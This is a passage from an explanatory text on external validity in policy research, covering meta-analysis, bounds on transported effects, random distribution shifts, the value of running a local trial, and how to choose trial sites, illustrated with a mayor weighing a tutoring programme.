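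Boyarsky and colleagues applied this method to seven randomised trials of microcredit, small loans to poor households, in seven countries. They left out one country at a time and used the other six to bound the effect of microcredit on household revenue there. The nine terms were the interest rate, the size of loans relative to income and how lenders promoted them, plus the squares and pairwise products of these. The effect was almost the same in Bosnia and Morocco, at 79.8 and 80.9 units of revenue. The table shows the gap between the lower and upper bounds as restrictions were added.

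| Restrictions | Bosnia | Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| No coefficient exceeds one standard deviation of revenue | about 4,800 | about 9,300 |
| Also, a higher interest rate does not raise the benefit of access to credit | about 4,400 | about 6,500 |
| Also, no square or product matters more than any of the three features themselves | 90 (from 37 to 127) | about 6,400 (from −1,653 to 4,763) |

The bounds for Morocco are useless, even with all three restrictions. Its lending conditions were far from anything in the other six countries. For Bosnia the bounds are narrow, exclude zero and contain the trial's result, but almost all of the narrowing comes from the last restriction, which is a strong one. It limits the product of promotion and loan size by the coefficient on the interest rate, which is not part of that product. Limiting each product only by the features that make it up narrowed the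 bounds by just 4%, and the sign was again unknown.

The Bosnian result is fragile in other ways. The bounds in the table ignore sampling error, and including it gives a range from −1,070 to 1,407. The method randomly divides the data to fit its models, and in four of seven divisions no coefficients satisfied all the restrictions. Dropping any one of the six source countries also left the sign of the effect undetermined. The result was more robust to changes in Bosnia's own interest rate and loan size.

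A random-effects analyst with the same six trials would omit most of the nine terms and treat their effects as part of τ. This gives a finite interval without any limits on coefficients, because the analyst assumes the target's departure comes from the same distribution as the other six. The bounds for Morocco show how much the interval depends on that assumption.

### Shifts without a direction

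Some differences between places come from many small accidents, such as which doctors refer patients to a hospital or which families moved to a town that year. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, model the difference between two populations in two stages. The first, systematic stage changes the mix of recorded characteristics, as when a hospital specialises in older patients. The second, random stage divides the population into many small cells, defined by characteristics and outcomes together, and makes each cell slightly more or less common, with neither direction favoured in advance.

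If there is only the random stage, the difference between the two places' sample averages of any variable has the variance

(1/n_s + 1/n_t + δ²) × the variable's own variance

where n_s and n_t are the sample sizes in the source and the target, and δ² measures the strength of the random shift. The first two terms are ordinary sampling error. With 400 pupils in each town and scores with a standard deviation of 1, they give a standard error of 0.071. If δ is 0.10, the correct figure is 0.122, and a million pupils in each town would bring it down only to 0.10. Like τ, δ doesn't shrink as samples grow.

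Researchers need many contexts to estimate τ but only two to estimate δ, because the same δ² applies to every variable, including those measured in both. Suppose they have data on 30 characteristics of the pupils in both towns, and the squared differences between the towns, in standard deviations, average 0.015. Sampling error explains 0.005 of this, so the estimate of δ² is 0.010. This is the same subtraction that gave τ², with characteristics in place of trials.

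The model also changes how a forecaster should use covariates. Reweighting the source to match the target exactly is right for systematic differences, but it wastes precision on random ones. For those, Jin and Rothenhäusler fit a model of outcomes to the source data, average its predictions over the people in both places, and correct for the model's average error in the source. By the formula above, the best weight for the source's people is

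(1/n_t) / (1/n_s + 1/n_t + δ²)

In the example, this is one sixth, whereas it would be one half without random shift. When both kinds of difference are present, the method reweights for the systematic part and pools for the random part. For a treatment effect, one can apply the method separately to the treated and untreated groups.

They tested the method on three multi-site collections of data where the target's outcomes were known. It had smaller errors than methods that only reweight, and its intervals contained the target's result more often in cases where reweighting alone gave intervals that were too narrow. Earlier studies they cite found the same problem in a large multi-site comparison, and also found that the differences left after adjustment had no consistent direction.

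The random stage assumes exchangeability, so it fails where exchangeability fails, as with Opower, whose later sites differed from its early ones in a consistent direction. The estimate of δ also assumes that outcomes shift about as much as the recorded characteristics do, relative to their spread. A town that volunteers because its head teachers are keen may have ordinary pupils, and its covariates would then not show that it is unusual.

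### Whether effects have a distribution at all

Some statisticians prefer not to treat contexts as draws from a distribution. Rice, Higgins and Lumley (2018), in *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis*, defend an analysis that assumes nothing about how the effects in different studies relate to one another. It averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. They show that even if the effects differ widely, this average estimates a weighted average of the effects in the populations studied. They call this the *fixed-effects* model, with an "s", to distinguish it from the common-effect model.

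For the five tutoring trials, the standard error is 0.06/√5 = 0.027 under the fixed-effects model and 0.057 under the random-effects model. The smaller figure is correct for a question about those five towns, because it leaves out the chance variation in which towns ran trials. In an example from Rice and colleagues, on a gene variant and blood pressure in six groups of people, the two methods give nearly the same average (−0.45 and −0.44), but the variances of those estimates differ by more than a factor of two.

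Stevens, in *The applicability to systematic reviews of common effect, random effects*, objects that when a review uses a precision-weighted average, the variances of whichever studies it happens to find define what it is estimating. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that the average may be of little interest if the studies' sizes are very unequal. Several small trials of magnesium for heart attacks suggested a benefit, but one with 58,050 patients found none, and a precision-weighted average of these trials mostly reflects the large one.

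The fixed-effects model can't predict an effect in a new context on its own because, as Rice and colleagues point out, its assumptions cover only the studies in the meta-analysis. One could add an assumption about how different a new effect might be, but they regard any particular choice as arbitrary. The random-effects model instead treats a new effect as another draw from the same distribution. The two positions are compatible because they answer different questions, and Higgins co-wrote both the paper with Rice and the 2009 paper behind the standard prediction interval. The mayor's question requires an assumption that links her town to the others.

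Rice and colleagues also distinguish between using a distribution because the studied places are a random sample and using one because the analyst judges them exchangeable. Exchangeability is easier to satisfy, but it describes only what the analyst knows. In 2009, an analyst who knew nothing about how Opower found its customers could sincerely have judged the early and later sites exchangeable, and the forecast for the later sites would still have been too high.

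Deaton and Cartwright (2018) argue in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that asking for external validity expects too much of a trial, and that trials should help to discover why things work instead of what works. A treatment has its effect through some mechanism and with the help of supporting conditions, which may be present in one place and absent in another.

Suppose tutoring raises scores by 0.30 in towns where the school timetable has a free hour for it, and has no effect elsewhere. In a region where four towns in five have a free hour, the average effect is 0.24 and τ is 0.12. In a region where only one town in five has a free hour, the average is 0.06 and τ is again 0.12. The average and τ depend on the share of towns with a free hour, so they would change if a ministry lengthened the school day. The mayor doesn't need either figure, because she can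 tell from her own town's timetable whether the effect is 0.30 or zero.

In a column that Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes, Deaton and Cartwright use a bridge as a metaphor for the argument from a trial to a policy. If someone merely asserts that the two settings are somehow similar, "the rigor in the trial does nothing to support a policy". This is a fair criticism of a forecast that takes μ̂ from a set of trials and applies it anywhere.

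The usual reply is that every forecast needs an assumption of similarity, including one that relies on mechanisms. The rule about the free hour helps the mayor only if a free hour does in her town what it did in the others, which is exchangeability given one more covariate. A World Bank blog post says that extrapolation always depends partly on assumptions, but that methods such as Hotz and colleagues' can make them less severe. A mayor who doesn't choose a model still makes assumptions. If she adopts tutoring because it worked elsewhere, she acts as if b and τ were both zero, and if she ignores every result from elsewhere, she acts as if τ were infinite.

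Knowledge of mechanisms can come from outside the trials, as with the timetable, so it can help even when there are few sites. But plausible explanations often predict poorly. In Orr and colleagues' test, the plain average usually predicted at least as well as moderators that earlier researchers had thought important. Allcott's guesses about why some customers respond more were largely right, but they left most of the decline in savings unexplained.

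The reply leaves open whether the distribution is a bell curve and whether its centre is the average of the places that happened to run trials, but it does suggest that forecasters should state their assumptions so that others can change them. For example, the mayor might suspect that volunteer towns gain between 0 and 0.08 more than hers would. With 20 trials, her forecast is then 0.12 to 0.20 instead of 0.20, and the lower end of her 95% interval falls from −0.02 to about −0.10, while the upper end stays at about 0.42. A colleague who thinks volunteers are more unusual than that can put in a larger number and see how the interval changes.

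## Extrapolating from existing trials or running a new one

Twenty trials from other towns give the mayor a forecast of 0.20, with a typical error of 0.103 and a 95% prediction interval from −0.02 to 0.42. She can act on the forecast now or run a trial in her own schools first.

Dehejia and colleagues propose that an official compare the prediction interval with the smallest effect that would justify the programme. She adopts the programme if the whole interval lies above this threshold, rejects it if the whole interval lies below, and runs a trial if the threshold lies inside. The mayor's interval just includes zero, so she would need a trial even if any gain justified tutoring. When forecast errors follow a bell curve, the rule calls for a trial whenever the chance that the effect lies on the wrong side of the threshold is above 2.5%, and with a threshold of zero the mayor's chance is 2.6%.

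In the census data, with a threshold of zero, a new trial was still warranted under the rule after more than 100 reference samples. Further samples of the same kind would have changed little. If a country's forecast is 3.5 percentage points, its interval excludes zero only when the typical error is below 1.8 points, and τ in those data is 2.3 points before any adjustment for covariates.

But an interval that includes the threshold doesn't show that a trial is worth its cost. The rule ignores how many pupils the decision affects, how much they lose from a wrong decision and how much the trial costs, so a village with 50 pupils and a city with 500,000 would both run one. Dehejia and colleagues present the rule as a simplification, a "reduced-form characterization" of fuller analyses, and assume that a local trial would be precise enough to be worth running whenever the existing evidence is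 ambiguous. They also sketch a fuller version, in which an official adopts the programme if its effect is likely enough to exceed some minimum. That minimum and the certainty she requires determine both the threshold and the interval, but this version also leaves out the cost of the trial.

### How much a local trial improves the forecast

The value of a trial depends on how much it could change the mayor's forecast. The table compares the full local trial from the earlier calculation with a smaller pilot. The combined estimate treats the forecast as a prior and weights the forecast and the local result by their precision (one divided by the variance).

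| What the mayor adds | Typical error | Weight on the local result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.103 | – |
| 180 more trials in other towns | 0.100 | – |
| A local pilot with 180 pupils (standard error 0.15) | 0.085 | 32% |
| A local trial with 1,100 pupils (standard error 0.06) | 0.052 | 75% |

A pilot of 180 pupils in her town predicts the effect there better than 180 full trials in other towns, because only a local trial measures how much the effect in her town differs from the average.

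The weights also keep her from overreacting to the pilot. If the pilot shows a loss of 0.05, it looks like a failure on its own, but the combined estimate is 0.12 because a pilot this small often misses the true effect by 0.15 or more.

A local trial also makes the forecast depend less on exchangeability. In the earlier example of towns that volunteered, her forecast was 0.08 too high. The full trial cuts the expected error from this source to 0.02, and the pilot cuts it to 0.05.

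But the trial measures the effect in one year, and the mayor is deciding about later years. This year's events affect the trial's result, and next year's effect will reflect new ones. If such events again account for 0.0015 of the variance in effects, the typical error after the full trial is 0.069 rather than 0.052.

### Whether the trial is worth its cost

A trial helps the mayor only if it changes her decision. Statisticians call the expected gain from better decisions the *value of information*.

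Suppose tutoring costs $500 per pupil, and the mayor thinks a gain of one standard deviation is worth $5,000. She needs an effect of at least 0.10 standard deviations to break even. Her forecast is 0.20, so without a trial she would adopt the programme and expect a net gain of $500 per pupil. A trial can help her only if its result leads her to drop the programme.

Before the trial, she can work out how her revised forecast is likely to vary. It is centred on 0.20, and its variance is the amount by which the trial reduces the variance of her error, so its standard deviation is √(0.103² − 0.052²), or 0.089. The revised forecast therefore falls below 0.10 about 13% of the time, and in those cases it is 0.045 below on average. Dropping the programme in those cases saves 0.13 × 0.045 = 0.006 standard deviations per pupil, averaged over all possible results, which is worth $30.

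In general, if s is the standard deviation of the revised forecast and z is the distance from the current forecast to the threshold, divided by s, the value per pupil is

s × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the area to its left. The table applies this formula to three possible costs of tutoring. The last column assumes that the full trial costs $100,000 to run.

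| Cost of tutoring per pupil | Effect needed | Value of full trial, per pupil | Value of pilot, per pupil | Pupils the programme must serve to repay the full trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $2 | 2 cents | 51,000 |
| $500 | 0.10 | $30 | $5 | 3,400 |
| $1,000 | 0.20 | $178 | $117 | 560 |

The prediction interval includes all three thresholds, so the rule of Dehejia and colleagues calls for a trial in every row. By the fuller calculation, a town with 5,000 pupils should run one in the second and third rows but not in the first.

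The value of a small pilot depends heavily on how large an effect the mayor needs. When she needs 0.10, she would drop tutoring only if the pilot showed a loss of more than 0.11, which happens about 4% of the time. When she needs 0.20, which is exactly her forecast, any result can determine her decision, so the pilot provides two thirds of the value of the full trial with a sixth of the pupils.

Waiting also has a cost, because in the second row the 550 or so pupils in the control group give up an expected net gain of $500 each, or about $280,000 in all. With this cost included, the programme would have to serve about 13,000 pupils to repay the trial. The cost disappears if the mayor can't hire enough tutors for everyone in the first year, because some pupils would go without tutoring anyway and she can choose them by lot.

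The result also depends strongly on τ. The full trial in the second row would be worth 11 cents per pupil if τ were 0.05 and $193 if τ were 0.20. The more towns differ, the less the mayor can rely on other towns' results and the more she needs her own. An estimate of τ from only a few trials is therefore a poor basis for this decision.

The calculation requires a probability for each possible effect. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* produces only bounds, and it notes that choosing a treatment from bounds requires a further criterion. One such criterion is *minimax regret*, choosing the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Suppose the bounds are −0.10 and 0.30 and the mayor needs an effect of at least 0.05. Adopting the programme could be worse than declining it by up to 0.15, and declining could be worse than adopting by up to 0.25, so under this criterion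 she adopts it.

### A biased local study or an unbiased trial elsewhere

The mayor may have a cheaper source of local evidence than a trial. If some schools in her town already offer tutoring, her staff can compare tutored and untutored pupils. The comparison is biased, because families who seek tutoring differ from families who don't. Its usefulness depends on whether it is more misleading than a forecast from other towns.

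Pritchett and Sandefur (2013), in *Context Matters for Size*, argue that it is often less misleading. They compare two mean squared errors. That of the local study is its sampling variance plus its squared bias. That of a trial from elsewhere is its sampling variance plus the variance of true effects between contexts. In the notation used for the mayor, the local study is the better guide when

b² + σ² < τ² + SE²

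where b and σ are the local study's bias and standard error.

Their simplest example is about class size. A randomised trial in India implied that ten more pupils in a class raised scores by 0.064 standard deviations, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An ordinary comparison of large and small classes in the same data gave 0.027, a squared error of 0.0014 relative to the trial's estimate. The Tennessee experiment found that ten more pupils lowered scores by 0.27. Applying that result to India would give a squared error of 0.112, about 80 times as large.

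The formula for the trial from elsewhere slightly understates its error. As with the single best match in the census data, the variance of the gap is 2τ² plus sampling error, and averaging many trials removes only one τ². This explains a finding in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2015), which extends the comparison to microcredit and migration. Local non-experimental evidence had a smaller error than experiments from elsewhere, and its advantage shrank as those experiments accumulated but did not necessarily reverse.

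Pritchett (2021), in *Let’s Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development*, makes the comparison for 32 countries. The question is how much more pupils learn in private schools than in public ones. The typical errors, in standard deviations of test scores, were:

- 0.234 from using the average true effect across all the countries
- 0.171 from using each country's own comparison, adjusted for family wealth but still biased
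- 0.098 from using each country's own comparison after subtracting the average bias of 0.140

The last two figures are related by 0.171² = 0.140² + 0.098². Most of the squared error in the local studies was a bias that the countries shared, which is easy to remove if someone has measured it. The remaining 0.098 is variation in the bias from country to country. It plays the same role as τ but is less than half as large here. The best forecast combining the uncorrected local comparison with the cross-country average gave the average some weight, but less than 40%.

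This comparison is weak because nobody knows the true effects in the 32 countries. Pritchett estimates them by statistically adjusting the same survey data, which is meant to give a lower bound on the effect, so the local estimates are partly tested against themselves. Pritchett also reports a larger advantage for the local comparisons, with the cross-country average about three times as inaccurate. But that figure assumes the true effect is halfway between the local estimate and the bound, which automatically halves the bias of every local study.

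In a blog post criticizing the 2013 paper, the World Bank economist Özler pointed out that part of the variation between countries came from one study in Bangladesh, which found that ten more pupils in a class changed scores by 3.5 standard deviations. Özler also pointed out that some of the supposed biases were differences between two non-experimental estimates, rather than between a non-experimental estimate and a trial, so they may be too small. Neither objection applies to the comparison of India with Tennessee, but that is a single pair of studies. Pritchett and Sandefur call the exercise illustrative because so few places have both kinds of estimate.

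Pritchett and Sandefur also argue that when non-experimental estimates differ between countries, anyone who assumes the true effect is the same everywhere must also assume that the bias differs. Özler sees no contradiction in this, because selection does run in different directions in different countries. In Tanzania, public secondary schools took the best pupils by examination, and private schools took many of the rest. In Colombia, rich families chose private schools. The example is a problem for both methods. A forecaster who subtracted Colombia's bias from a Tanzanian comparison would increase its error.

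For the mayor, a local comparison with a standard error of 0.03 is more accurate than her forecast only if its bias is below about 0.10. A bias like the 0.171 in the private-school data would make it much less accurate than the forecast, and with the average bias removed the two would be about equal. The case for the local study is therefore weaker for a programme with a small τ, and weaker still if covariates bring τₓ down to 0.063. A local comparison is impossible for a programme that nobody in town has tried. The mayor can estimate τ from trials in other towns, but she can't estimate the bias of a comparison in her own town without a trial there, so she needs evidence from places that have run both a trial and an ordinary comparison. Pritchett and Sandefur point out that a trial which collects data before the programme starts can often supply both.

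She can combine the forecast with the local comparison. If the remaining bias has a typical size of 0.098, averages zero and is unrelated to her town's departure, she can treat the local comparison as a noisy trial with a variance of 0.098² + 0.03². Weighting each source by its precision brings her typical error to 0.073, which is lower than with either source alone or with the forecast and the 180-pupil pilot combined.

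Özler also pooled studies of cash transfers to poor families. Every estimated effect on schooling was positive, but the predicted range for a new programme still included zero, and the usual characteristics explained little of the variation. Özler concluded that "there is no substitute for experimenting on your own". The value-of-information calculation supports a new trial for a large programme with a forecast near the threshold, but usually not for a village that can easily abandon tutoring if it disappoints.

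### Where to run new trials

A ministry or research funder, by contrast, can decide which towns run the next trials. Which towns are best depends on whether it wants one result to apply widely or wants to learn why results differ.

Suppose it can afford only one trial and will use the result as the forecast for every town. In the earlier example with 20 towns, the effect rises by 0.077 for each standard deviation in the share of pupils behind in reading, and τₓ is 0.063. The typical error across all towns is 0.13 if the trial town's share is average and 0.20 if it is two standard deviations from the average. The error is smaller in the first case because a town in the middle of the covariate range is on average closest to all the others.

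Dehejia and colleagues found this pattern when they used each census in turn to predict the effect in all the others. They ranked the censuses by a combination of covariates, weighted by how well each covariate predicted the effect, and the average error was lowest for the census at the median, the United States in 1980. The best second site, given the first, was Chile in 1982. A planner can't know those weights before running the trials, so the researchers also ranked the censuses by *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a place is from the others and allows for correlations between covariates. The sites closest to the rest again predicted best.

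The gain was small, and the average error stayed between about 3.8 and 4.3 points wherever the first site was. A place with typical covariates can also have an atypical effect. The American effect in 1980 was 6.1 points and the average was 3.4, so using 6.1 unadjusted as the forecast everywhere gives a typical error of about 3.6 points. Using Brazil's 1991 effect of 4.0 points would have reduced that error to about 2.5, but nobody could have known in advance that it would be the better choice.

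To learn how effects vary, Dehejia and colleagues instead recommend running new trials in the places farthest from the existing sites. The slope of a fitted line has variance (τₓ² + σ²)/Σz², and trials far from the average add most to Σz². Suppose the ministry adds four trials to the 20. If all four are in average towns, the standard error of the slope stays at 0.019. If two are in towns two standard deviations above the average and two are in towns equally far below, it falls to 0.015. For a town with many weak readers (z = 2), the typical error falls from 0.077 to 0.072 with the new trials at the extremes, compared with 0.076 if they are in average towns. The improvement is modest because most of the error comes from τₓ. The method also assumes a straight-line relationship. If the effect levels off in the poorest towns, trials at the two extremes alone would not reveal it.

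When towns differ in more ways than there are trials, a trial in the right new town can provide information that no number of extra pupils in the existing trials could. In the earlier example from *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, trials at (0, 0) and (1, 1) determine only the sum of two coefficients. A third trial at (2, 2) would add no information, because the first two already determine its result. A trial at (1, 0) would determine both coefficients. The microcredit analysis, with nine terms and six countries, would need at least four more countries with suitably different lending conditions.

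Several recent methods choose a whole set of sites at once. *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* (Bouyamourn, 2026) describes two from 2024. Egami and Lee choose sites whose weighted averages closely match the characteristics of each site left out, with a penalty for using outliers. Olea and colleagues assume that effects change no faster than a known rate as covariates change. They choose sites to minimise the worst-case regret of a policymaker who must make a decision for each place on a known list. This means minimising the total distance from every place to its nearest trial, which operations researchers call the *k-median problem*.

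Bouyamourn's own method is for planners who expect the programme to end up in places unlike the available trial sites. The squared error is the sum of the squared gap in average effects between the adopting places and the trial sites, which depends on the choice of sites, and the sampling variance, which depends on the design of the trials. If effects change smoothly with covariates, a small difference in covariates between the two groups allows only a small gap in effects. The planner names a direction in which the adopting places may differ, for example towards poorer schools, and a maximum size for the difference. An algorithm then chooses trial sites to keep the largest possible difference in covariates as small as it can.

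Suppose 40% of pupils are behind in reading in the average candidate town, and planners expect the adopting towns to average somewhere between 40% and 50%. Using the slope above, trials in towns that average 40% could be wrong by up to 0.077, compared with at most 0.04 for trials in towns that average 45%.

Bouyamourn tested the method on data from the Tennessee class-size experiment and from a microcredit trial in rural Morocco. In the simulations, the Tennessee schools were richer than the schools that would later adopt smaller classes, and the Moroccan villages had more economic potential than later ones. Under these assumptions, the method had a smaller average bias and mean squared error than existing methods. This is a favourable test, because the populations shifted in the direction the method was designed to guard against. The method can't balance characteristics that nobody has recorded,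 such as how keen the head teachers are, and Bouyamourn recommends spending more on information about sites before choosing them.
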